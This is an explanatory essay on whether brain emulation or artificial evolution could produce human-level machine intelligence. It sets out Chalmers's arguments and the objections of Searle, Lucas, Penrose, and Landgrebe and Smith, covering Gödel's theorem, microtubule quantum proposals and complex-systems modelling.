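# Why brain emulation and machine evolution would not produce machine intelligence, according to critics of strong AI

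## What are the emulation and evolution arguments, and what do their critics deny?

The emulation argument and the evolution argument both conclude that human beings can build machines at least as intelligent as themselves. The emulation argument holds that if the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings in a computer, and the copy would be intelligent. The evolution argument holds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too. The philosopher David Chalmers set out both arguments as short lists of premises in *The Singularity* (2010).

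Critics disagree with him, and they also disagree with one another about where the arguments go wrong. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think no computer model of a human being will ever be good enough to behave like one. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they restate their view that human-level machine intelligence is "mathematically impossible". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle was willing to imagine a program that copied every neuron firing in a speaker's brain, but denied that running it would produce any understanding.

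Chalmers used the two arguments as the first step of a longer one about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines as clever as people design cleverer machines, which then design even cleverer ones. He numbered his premises so that readers could see which ones an opponent has to deny and what follows from denying them.

### The emulation argument

Lightly reworded, it runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
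2. Before long, we will be able to emulate that machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "AI" here only for artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, so a chess program or a spam filter does not qualify. The more common term today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that handles the range of problems humans handle at least as well as they do, whether or not it has a mind.

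"Machine", by contrast, is used broadly to mean any system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. A machine in this sense, such as a liver, needs no designer or purpose and need not be digital. Chalmers thinks that what we know of biology and physics suggests that every organ of the body, including the brain, is such a system. The objection that brains are nothing like cars or laptops therefore does not challenge the premise. The opponent he takes most seriously is the Cartesian dualist, who holds that a nonphysical mind intervenes in the brain's workings. He thinks the evidence is against this view, though he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

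To "emulate" the brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of its behaviour. Chalmers took the word from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He gives two arguments for the premise that we will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that, in principle, a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and a close enough simulation of those processes will emulate any machine. The second is that our ability to understand and simulate biological machines keeps growing, and we have seen no limit to it so far. The first argument doesn't estimate how much computation this would take. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge of their own project that even if a computer could in theory calculate whatever the brain calculates, the calculation might not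 be feasible.

The phrase "before long" partly closes that gap, because Chalmers lets it mean "within centuries". In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put its probability before 2100 at somewhat over one half. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to 26 commentaries that shares the first paper's main title, he allows the rest of this century for simulating individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change, another century for any remaining internal structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Even so, they show that a critic must do more than give evidence that emulation is fifty or a hundred years away, since the premise would still hold.

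A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would count. He keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were simply anything that prevents AI, the argument would reach only the trivial conclusion that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. Landgrebe and Smith's objection falls outside this definition, since they deny that we have the capacity at all.

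That leaves the premise that an emulated brain would be AI. Part of it is true by definition, because a model that failed to reproduce approximate patterns of human behaviour would not be an emulation. The rest is the claim that reproducing those patterns is enough for intelligence. For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, understood as the physical outputs a system produces. He thinks there is more to a mind than behaviour, but he also thinks that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious, and that this conclusion is important enough to argue for without first settling what consciousness is.

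### The evolution argument

The second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers argues that human-level intelligence is attainable, since evolution produced it without any prior intelligence or planning. Designers who can plan should be able to produce it much faster. To rule out the reply that evolution had help, he suggests inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in the opening premise. Anyone who believes in divine guidance or extraordinary luck will then reject that premise, and the conditional that follows becomes easier to accept.

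The argument does not specify a method. Chalmers mentions artificial evolution, in which a program varies a population of candidate AIs and keeps the better ones, as one route among several. Critics' objections depend partly on whether they think he is recommending that route or only pointing out that intelligence is possible. In the later paper, he adds that nobody would have to re-create the history of life, only run a relevantly similar process that ends in an intelligent system.

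Chalmers still thought the evolution argument worth taking seriously, but two worries from the commentaries led him to give it a "secondary role" and rest his case on emulation. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, suggested that evolution might depend on more complexity than we could reproduce in the time allowed. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, however rarely it produces intelligence, so our existence is weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy.

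### Strong AI, AGI and two ways to fail

In 1980 Searle attacked "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and not merely imitate one. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying after his hamburger arrived burned to a crisp, the program could answer that he had not eaten it. Strong AI in Searle's sense is different from AGI. Nobody thought Schank's program had general intelligence, but some people said it understood the story, and Searle rejected that claim.

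A very limited program might therefore have a mind, if strong AI is true, and a machine might match people at every task without having one. Later usage has blurred this distinction. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017), a paper on engineering AGI, uses "Strong AI" as another name for it. A reader who applies that meaning to Searle will wrongly think he predicted that computers would never do certain things.

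The distinction between strong AI and AGI separates two ways a brain emulation could fail. First, it might never behave like a person. It might run for a while and then drift into noise, or hold a conversation on familiar subjects but fail on new ones. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) expect this kind of failure. In *Why machines do not understand*, they say that computers can only partly emulate a human being, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. Second, the emulation might behave exactly like a person but have no mind. Searle thought this was inevitable if the computer only ran a program.

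Sandberg and Bostrom rank brain emulations on a scale of success. An emulation partway up the scale shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. A more successful one resembles a particular individual, and at the next level the resemblance is so close that, in the limiting case, people who know the individual cannot tell the two apart. They separately list a "mind emulation", which has conscious experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone will reach the behavioural levels, whereas Searle's objection would apply even to an emulation that had reached all of them.

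If emulations cannot be made to behave like people, Chalmers's argument fails as he stated it. If they behave like people but have no minds, that does not refute his argument, because he stipulated that by intelligence he meant only behaviour. The lack of a mind would still matter a great deal to anyone hoping to live on as an emulation. Tests of behaviour could show that an emulation does not behave like a person, but they could not show that an emulation which passed them all had no mind.

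### Simulation, emulation and duplication

Much of the disagreement depends on the difference between simulation, emulation and duplication, which a pendulum clock can illustrate. A simulation is a computation that represents how a process unfolds. A phone app that gets the time from the network and draws a clock face with moving hands is a simple simulation of the clock. An emulation is a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a system's behaviour by imitating its internal workings. A program emulates the clock if it models the weight, gears and pendulum, and moves the drawn hands only because the modelled gears have turned. Lengthening the modelled pendulum would make the program lose time, as it would with the real clock. Duplication means producing another real instance of the thing, as a clockmaker does by cutting and assembling a second set of brass wheels.

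Sandberg and Bostrom give the first two notions a mathematical form. Suppose a system has a state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes account of inputs I, and suppose a function g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It also emulates the first if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The telephone app simulates without emulating, because its outputs O are right but its rule F does not match f.

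Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, apply the distinction to people. They suggest that a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would draw on the stored memory, or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

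Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" only for models that match outputs without reproducing their causes, while Searle applied the word to any computer model, including one that follows the brain synapse by synapse. His accusation that his opponents confused simulation with duplication therefore covered emulations too. In his view, an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours, with real neurons, axons and dendrites, could obviously think, because whoever duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects.

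Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to do for a particular brain what the second program does for the clock. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three steps.

- **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin sections and image them, typically with an electron microscope. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford judged that the images would have to resolve details of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.
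- **Reconstruct.** Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses where neurons meet, identifies the types of cell and estimates how strongly each connection acts. The result is a database of the brain's parts. It includes the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, together with the numbers needed to set the parts in motion.
- **Run.** A computer updates the state of every part from moment to moment by local rules, and links the model to a simulated or robotic body so that it has something to sense and something to move.

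Zanichelli and colleagues now count recording activity in living brains as a separate capability, because wiring alone does not reveal how the cells behave. Brain emulation requires surprisingly little theory, since its builders would need to know the parts and the rules by which neighbouring parts affect each other, but not how these produce intelligence. This appealed strongly to Chalmers, who believed that the bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms.

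### Functionalism

An emulated brass clock can tell the time, but it has no weight. An emulation preserves some properties of the original and not others, so whether an emulated brain would have a mind depends on which kind of property a mind is. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays it. On this view, pain is whatever state injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, distress and efforts to make it stop. Neurons play that role in humans, but something else might play it in another creature or a computer, and the state would still be pain. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. If functionalism is true, an emulation that preserves a brain's causal organisation also preserves its mental states, so an emulated brain would be AI even if "AI" means a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom say that their "mind emulation"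 assumes multiple realizability, but that the purely behavioural levels of emulation seem to need no strong metaphysical assumption. Chalmers holds a functionalist view of which systems are conscious, while Searle rejected functionalism outright.

### Who denies what

Chalmers sorted his earlier opponents by the premise they reject. He listed the philosophers J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Ned Block and the physicist Roger Penrose alongside Searle, and remarked that Dreyfus and Penrose leave room for artificial systems that are not ordinary computers. He later answered other commentators, including the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that human thought exceeds what any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can do. Landgrebe and Smith dispute several of the premises. Hawley (2022), in *The Robots Are Coming*, a review of their book *Why Machines Will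 Never Rule the World*, describes them as attacking Chalmers's premises one by one. He places their remark about evolution under the emulation argument, but it bears more directly on the evolution argument.

| Premise | Who rejects or doubts it | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation: the brain is a machine | Lucas | Gödel's theorem shows that people surpass any machine |
| | Cartesian dualists | A nonphysical mind acts on the brain |
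| | Landgrebe and Smith, as Hawley reports them | Living things sustain and reproduce themselves, unlike inanimate systems |
| Emulation: we will be able to emulate it | Dreyfus, Penrose, Bringsjord | Human thought is not the kind of process a digital computer can carry out |
| | Landgrebe and Smith | No mathematical model can capture so complex a system |
| | Plotnitsky | The brain may be too complex to emulate in the time allowed |
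| Emulation: an emulated brain would be AI | Searle, Block | The right behaviour does not guarantee a mind (no objection if "AI" means behaviour alone) |
| Evolution: evolution produced human-level intelligence | Believers in supernatural guidance | Mechanical processes were not enough |
| Evolution: if it did, we can produce AI | Plotnitsky | Evolution may involve more complexity than we can reproduce |
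| | Shulman and Bostrom (a doubt) | Our existence may be the result of extraordinary luck |
| | Landgrebe and Smith, as Hawley reports them | Evolution and human activity are not equivalent |

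## Does the brain do something that no computer can compute?

Chalmers calls any law-governed system a "machine," but a digital computer is a much narrower kind of system. It follows a finite list of rules step by step, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any such procedure. The brain could therefore be a machine in Chalmers's sense and still do something that no program can reproduce. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose thought our grasp of arithmetic was an example, and Penrose looked for its physical source inside neurons. Another argument is that physical quantities seem to vary continuously, while a computer stores only finitely many digits.

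### Gödel's theorem and the mind

Lucas and Penrose both rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can handle a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

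Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove the denial of G. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, which means that G is true but the system cannot prove it.

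Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, built an argument about minds on this result:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions.
2. With enough time and paper, someone could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. The arithmetical truths the machine can produce are then the theorems of a formal system.
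3. If that system is consistent and covers simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
6. The same holds for any machine anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

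Lucas held that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't defeat his argument, because it makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A routine that adds such sentences automatically doesn't help either, because the routine is itself a finite rule, and the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too. He also allowed the machine to make random choices, provided it chose only among legitimate steps.

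Turing had already objected that a person who wins this contest has beaten only one machine, not all machines at once. Lucas thought beating one was enough. He compared the dispute to a game in which an opponent names a particular machine as the mind's equal and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. He conceded that what he found might be trivial and that machines might simulate any single piece of mental behaviour, but he denied that one machine could simulate all of it. An emulation of Lucas's brain would have to simulate all of his mental behaviour, since it would be a program that asserted whatever he would assert.

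### Knowing that you are consistent

Gödel's theorem shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true. People have no special advantage in grasping this, since standard systems of arithmetic can prove the same conditional about themselves. Gödel's second theorem shows that these systems cannot prove their own consistency. So at step 4, the person outdoes the machine only by knowing that the machine's system is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but Lucas needs people to be able to know this about every consistent system, including one as complicated as himself.

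The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this difficulty in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, nobody can construct a system's Gödel sentence without a solid understanding of how the system works, and the system a human mind follows might be too complex for any human to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him. They might well help him write the sentence, but to know it was true, he would still need to be sure that a set of rules too large for anyone to survey never led to a contradiction.

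Lucas's argument requires everything the simulated person would assert to be consistent, and mathematicians' record gives little reason for confidence that it would be. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was not until 1890 that Percy Heawood showed it was faulty. An accurate emulation of a mathematician of the time might have accepted the proof too. The computer could update every simulated neuron correctly while the simulated mathematician made a mistake, so accurate calculations don't guarantee consistent assertions.

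Lucas argued that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than settled policies. He pointed out that every statement is provable in an inconsistent system, whereas people refuse to assert just anything and withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He also thought a person could step outside any formal system and argue informally for his own consistency, which he has to assume in order to think at all. These points make it reasonable to treat ourselves as broadly consistent, but they don't let us know that we are. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to be inconsistent.

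An emulation of Lucas could also declare itself consistent as readily as he did. Gödel's second theorem only prevents a consistent system from proving the arithmetical formula that expresses its own consistency. That formula would be enormous, and neither Lucas nor his emulation would be likely to recognise that it was about him.

C. H. Whiteley made the same point in 1962 with a parody, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true, and nobody would conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

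Penrose tried to avoid the need to inspect the system at all. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, noticed that Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains two Gödelian arguments, and he found the neglected second one much more interesting. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F.
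3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But if I am F, then F′ can do whatever I can do on that assumption, so it can establish the sentence after all.
6. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my powers of reasoning.

Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. He argues that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, the contradiction at the end of the argument is no reason to reject the assumption that F captures one's reasoning. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors and that only what they hold to be "unassailably" true has to be sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had raised the case of Kempe's proof, found the idea of unassailable truth far too vague.

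Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't exclude it. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also sees reasons to doubt that people can come to know the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. Without that premise, the brain may be carrying out a computation too complicated for people to verify, which supporters of emulation can accept.

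### Quantum processes in microtubules

Penrose concluded that human understanding is not computable, so he needed a physical process that could account for it. Existing physics was little help, because a computer with enough time can calculate how a quantum state develops between measurements and how probable each measurement result is. Standard theory treats the result itself as random. Penrose therefore looked to physics that nobody has yet discovered. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summarised Penrose's position as claiming that nobody can build artificial minds without such physics.

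With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose located the process in microtubules, hollow tubes of protein that stiffen cells and serve as tracks for moving material around inside them. The proteins can change shape. On the proposal, many of them together enter a superposition, a quantum state that combines two alternative shapes. Penrose thinks gravity brings such a state to an end after a time of about

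τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A larger difference makes the superposition collapse sooner. Penrose supposes that the outcome of the collapse is neither random nor computable, and that it influences thought by altering the strength of synapses.

Penrose's proposal requires a quantum superposition to survive in warm, wet tissue for long enough to affect thought. The vision scientist Stanley Klein objected in 1995 that the brain is too hot for this and its proteins can vibrate in too many ways. He added that Penrose never described a change to a synapse that quantum mechanics could produce but classical physics could not. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that decoherence, the loss of a superposition through contact with its surroundings, would occur in a microtubule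 many orders of magnitude faster than neurons fire.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different superposition from the one Hameroff and Penrose proposed. Their calculation gave a much longer lifetime, though still shorter than a nerve impulse, and they suggested that ordered water around the tubes might extend it further. The two sides disagreed about what to put into the calculation, and neither had measured such a superposition in a living neuron.

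Later experiments have tested less ambitious claims. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules play some part in how the anaesthetic works, but ordinary chemistry might explain the result. The same year, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules in solution showed signs of a collective quantum effect in how they emit ultraviolet light. That effect concerns light, not the shapes of proteins, and a computer can solve the equations that predict it.

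To confirm Penrose's proposal, an experiment would have to show that the collapse of a quantum superposition follows a non-computable rule and that the brain uses it. Finding a long-lived superposition in a working neuron would not be enough, because the neuron might be acting as a small quantum computer, which an ordinary computer can simulate, though often very slowly. McDermott and Chalmers both say that the Gödelian argument is the main reason to expect non-computable collapse in the brain, so the quantum proposal loses most of its support if that argument fails.

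### Continuous quantities

The voltage across a neuron's membrane can apparently take any value within a range. Computers round such values, which is usually harmless because a programmer can keep more digits for a better answer. Mathematicians call a number computable if some program can produce its digits to any requested precision. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that even the wave equation, which describes the spread of sound, can have a solution that is not computable when its starting conditions are computable.

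A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a wave starts at rest, travels at speed 1 and has a starting height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from a central point. At a later time t, the height at the centre is

f(t) + t f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of f. At time 1, the height at the centre therefore depends on the slope of the starting wave at distance 1.

Suppose we number all computer programs and add to f one ripple for each program that eventually halts. The ripple for program n has a slope of 2⁻ⁿ at distance 1, but it is narrower and lower the longer the program runs before halting. We can calculate the height of f to a million digits by running the programs for a limited time, because programs that halt later add too little height to matter. But a ripple's slope at distance 1 doesn't depend on how long its program runs. To calculate the total slope to any precision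 requested, we would need to know which programs ever halt, and Turing proved that no program can determine that in every case. The height at the centre at time 1 is therefore a definite number that no computer can calculate to arbitrary precision.

The proof relies on arbitrarily small ripples. Brain tissue is made of molecules, so it couldn't hold ripples much smaller than a molecule. Pour-El and Richards also found that the non-computability disappears if one measures the difference between waves by energy instead of by height at each point. Their theorem shows that a law of physics can have non-computable solutions, but it gives no reason to think that a neuron ever follows one.

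Arkady Plotnitsky makes a more general objection. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), Plotnitsky holds that nobody can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which contradicts one of Chalmers's two reasons for thinking that we will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers treated this as a worry about complexity and answered it with his estimate of a few centuries' work, but more time would not help if such simulation were impossible in principle.

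If the obstacle is quantum indeterminacy, however, a program can still draw outcomes at random with the right probabilities, though it will not reproduce the outcomes that occurred in a particular brain. Kuhn observes in *Virtual Immortality* that quantum indeterminacy affects bricks as much as brains, so its special relevance to the brain is questionable.

A better reply to both worries is that neurons are noisy. The channels that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random, and a synapse often releases no transmitter when an impulse arrives. If random disturbances keep changing the third digit of a voltage, the brain cannot be storing anything it needs in the twentieth digit. A model should then be close enough if its rounding errors are smaller than the noise and it adds random variation. Small errors may still grow, as small disturbances in the brain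 do, but the model only has to behave in a way that the brain might have behaved.

This reply assumes that the fluctuations are noise. Penrose would say that some apparently random events follow a non-computable rule that the brain exploits, so a model that replaced them with random numbers would leave out something essential. But he would need evidence of such a rule, and the fact that voltages are continuous isn't evidence of one.

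### Building the non-computable process

Chalmers's conclusion doesn't depend on winning any of these disputes because, as he points out, his argument doesn't require AI to be a computational system. If the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes, those are still natural processes, and engineers might build a device that uses them too. In reply to Selmer Bringsjord, he added that an ordinary computer might even control the construction of such a device. The theory of computation limits what a program can calculate from its own resources and its digital inputs, but a program that could observe and manipulate non-computable processes in nature might use them to assemble a machine more powerful than itself.

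Lucas similarly allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, but he would then have refused to call it a machine. His disagreement with Chalmers over whether people could create an intelligent artefact is therefore partly about what the word "machine" means.

Chalmers's answer defends the conclusion that people can create AI, but not the claim that a digital computer could run it. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan for whole-brain emulation would fail if the brain depended on a process that software cannot imitate. Chalmers would also lose one of his reasons for expecting success within centuries, because he could no longer appeal to the simulation of microphysics. Someone would first have to discover the non-computable process and learn to control it, which would presumably require a good model of the process. Landgrebe and Smith accept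 that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they deny that anyone can model it well enough.

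## Why do Landgrebe and Smith say that no model of a brain could be good enough?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reduce their case to a few lines in the foreword. Lightly reworded, those lines are:

- A1. An AGI would have to be at least about as intelligent as human beings.
- A2. Engineers can achieve that only by emulating the human neurocognitive system (the brain and the rest of the central nervous system) in software.
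- B1. Emulating a system's behaviour in software takes a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

A1 comes from their definition of AGI. B4 follows from B1, B2 and B3, and C follows from A1, A2 and B4. Anyone who rejects C therefore has to reject A2, B1, B2 or B3.

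A2 is a large claim. Without it, B4 would rule out copying the brain but not building a general intelligence of some other design. The complexity of brains does not by itself settle whether another design could work, and Landgrebe and Smith argue against such designs in other chapters.

Landgrebe and Smith support B1 by arguing that prediction requires a mathematical model of causes. A naturalist can describe in plain English how a parrot forages, but she needs such a model to predict what the parrot will do. Whether an emulation needs to predict the brain it copies is open to dispute.

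The argument depends mostly on B2, which would rule out much more than artificial people. In the foreword, Landgrebe and Smith deny that engineers will ever match the general cognitive abilities of a crow. They had already said the same of bees and ants in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021). In that paper, they took their standard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

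### Logic systems, complex systems and adequate models

Landgrebe and Smith have in mind a model that is "synoptic and adequate". Jonathan Simon reports their definitions in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. A model is synoptic if someone can use it to engineer a system or part of one, or to emulate the system's behaviour. It is adequate relative to a set of requirements if the resulting artefact or emulation meets all of them. Some adequate models are almost exact, meaning their errors are too small to measure. Others have measurable errors that make no difference to the model's purpose. For example, a tide table that is wrong by three centimetres is adequate for a harbour pilot.

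The claim that no model of the brain is adequate means little without a stated requirement. Landgrebe and Smith require the machine to cope with the world people live in about as well as people do.

Landgrebe and Smith think adequate models exist only for what they call logic systems, whose behaviour we can predict with the equations of physics and the rules of logic. These include all engineered devices, and also the solar system, considered as a set of bodies that attract one another. Some engineers work by trial and error without writing down a model, but Landgrebe and Smith reply that someone could always model a working device to within about the error of measurement. They also count artificial neural networks as logic systems, because even GPT-3, a language model with about 175 billion parameters, was an algorithm running on a computer.

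Landgrebe and Smith use the steam engine as one example of a logic system. An engineer can describe how it works with a few variables, such as the position of each piston and the pressure in the boiler, and can regulate a locomotive's speed by changing the pressure. In a footnote, however, they add that the engine is a logic system only with respect to its main function, and that it is a complex system if we consider how energy dissipates in the boiler.

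Supporters of emulation can use that footnote. A locomotive driver doesn't need to know how each swirl of steam moves, because only the pressure matters to the pistons. Most of the molecular activity inside a neuron may matter just as little to thinking. For Simon, the issue is whether everything except the computation is "just noise" where intelligence is concerned. If it is, the brain might be a logic system in its main function, however complex it is otherwise. Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to show not only that the brain is complex, but also that its complexity affects its intelligence.

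### Which variables belong in the model?

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems and say that living things have all of them. Simon (2023) called this list the linchpin of their master argument. Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, in which a rule f turns a state x and inputs I into the next state, helps show how each property would affect an emulation. A modeller has to know which variables make up x, what f is, and what values x starts with.

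The variables of a brain are hard to list because its elements change. A brain grows and loses synapses, whereas a steam engine keeps the pistons and valves it was built with. Landgrebe and Smith also count learning as a change of this kind, because a child who learns to swim or play tag begins to vary in ways she did not before. In their terms, the brain's phase space, the space of all the states it can be in, has gained dimensions. A modeller has to choose a phase space before writing any equations. When the brain acquires a variable that is not in the model, the model becomes inaccurate, and this can happen suddenly.

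Programmers can partly answer this objection. Software can create new variables while it runs, so a simulated neuron can grow a synapse if the programmer has supplied a rule for it. But programmers can't write rules for changes that nobody foresaw. A modeller can avoid many of these by describing the brain in finer detail, since a new synapse consists of the same kinds of molecules as an old one, and learning to swim adds no new kind of atom. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that delimiting a system means choosing a level of detail. A finer description needs vastly more variables, so the problem becomes one of computing power and measurement rather than principle.

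Context-dependence blurs the line between the state x and the inputs I. A car or a steam engine works the same way wherever it is, within limits, but a living thing changes its behaviour, and sometimes its parts, with its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a housefly, which flies competently until it gets behind a window pane and then becomes erratic. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland 2024), a mostly sympathetic discussion of the book, includes their human example of pauses in conversation. How long a pause is appropriate depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, on the other person's social standing, and on whether he has just looked at his phone.

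Landgrebe and Smith cite *One Boy's Day* to show how many contexts a person meets. In this book of about 450 pages, psychologists recorded everything a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town did on 26 April 1949. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a machine that emulates human mental activity must include subsystems for dealing with this whole, ever-changing range of environments.

But the boy perceived the town through his senses, and his brain already stored what he had learned, so nobody had to build a model of Kansas for him. An emulation that received the same kinds of signals through a robot body would be in the same position, and its builders would not have to list its surroundings in advance. They would still have to reproduce whatever in the boy's brain enabled him to respond to his surroundings, including his ability to learn.

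### Can anyone write down the rule?

Element-dependent interactions and force overlay concern the rule f. In Newton's account of the planets, one law of attraction covers every pair of bodies, and we need to know only each body's mass and motion. In a cell, however, a molecule's behavior depends on what kind of molecule it is. For example, a kinase is an enzyme that moves a phosphate group from ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, to a protein. The kinase, the ATP and the protein each have a different role, and no single formula covers all three.

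Like the parts of a steam engine, parts of the brain have different roles, but the brain has many more of them and their roles can change. For example, the transmitter GABA inhibits most neurons in the adult brain but appears to excite many immature ones. A modeller therefore needs a very long catalogue of special rules, along with rules for when they change. This makes the work enormous, although a computer can still store a long catalogue.

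Force overlay means that all four fundamental forces (gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces) act in the system together. This is the weakest item on the list. The nuclear forces hold atomic nuclei together in steam engines as well as brains, so their presence does not distinguish the two. The chemistry and electrical activity of neurons are electromagnetic, and a modeller can usually treat the nuclei as fixed. Simon also doubts that brains have this property in any sense that matters.

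The engine and the brain seem at first to be equally driven. A driven system has a supply of energy, such as coal for the engine or food for the brain, that keeps it from settling into equilibrium, a state that does not change unless something disturbs it. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas at equilibrium without tracking individual molecules, but they have no comparable general shortcut for systems far from equilibrium.

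Yet driven systems can be very regular. *Dissipative structures as an alternative to the machine metaphor of the mind* (2022) defines a kind of "dynamical stability" in which a constant flow of energy keeps a system in a steady state or a repeating cycle, to which it returns after a small disturbance. A heartbeat and a well-regulated engine both behave this way.

In a passage on Chalmers that Hawley quotes, Landgrebe and Smith distinguish animate from inanimate drivenness. Living things make their own energy-storing molecules from sunlight or chemical compounds, and use them to survive and reproduce. An inanimate driven system depends on an external supply and does neither. Landgrebe and Smith say Chalmers misses this difference when he calls the brain a machine, and that the drivenness of living things prevents us from modelling the laws that govern them.

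The distinction is real, but it doesn't contradict the premise that the brain is a machine. Chalmers meant only that the brain consists of parts that follow laws, and Landgrebe and Smith agree. Their actual objection is to his next premise, that we will be able to emulate the brain. To support it, they need to explain why a system that feeds itself is harder to model than one that a stoker feeds.

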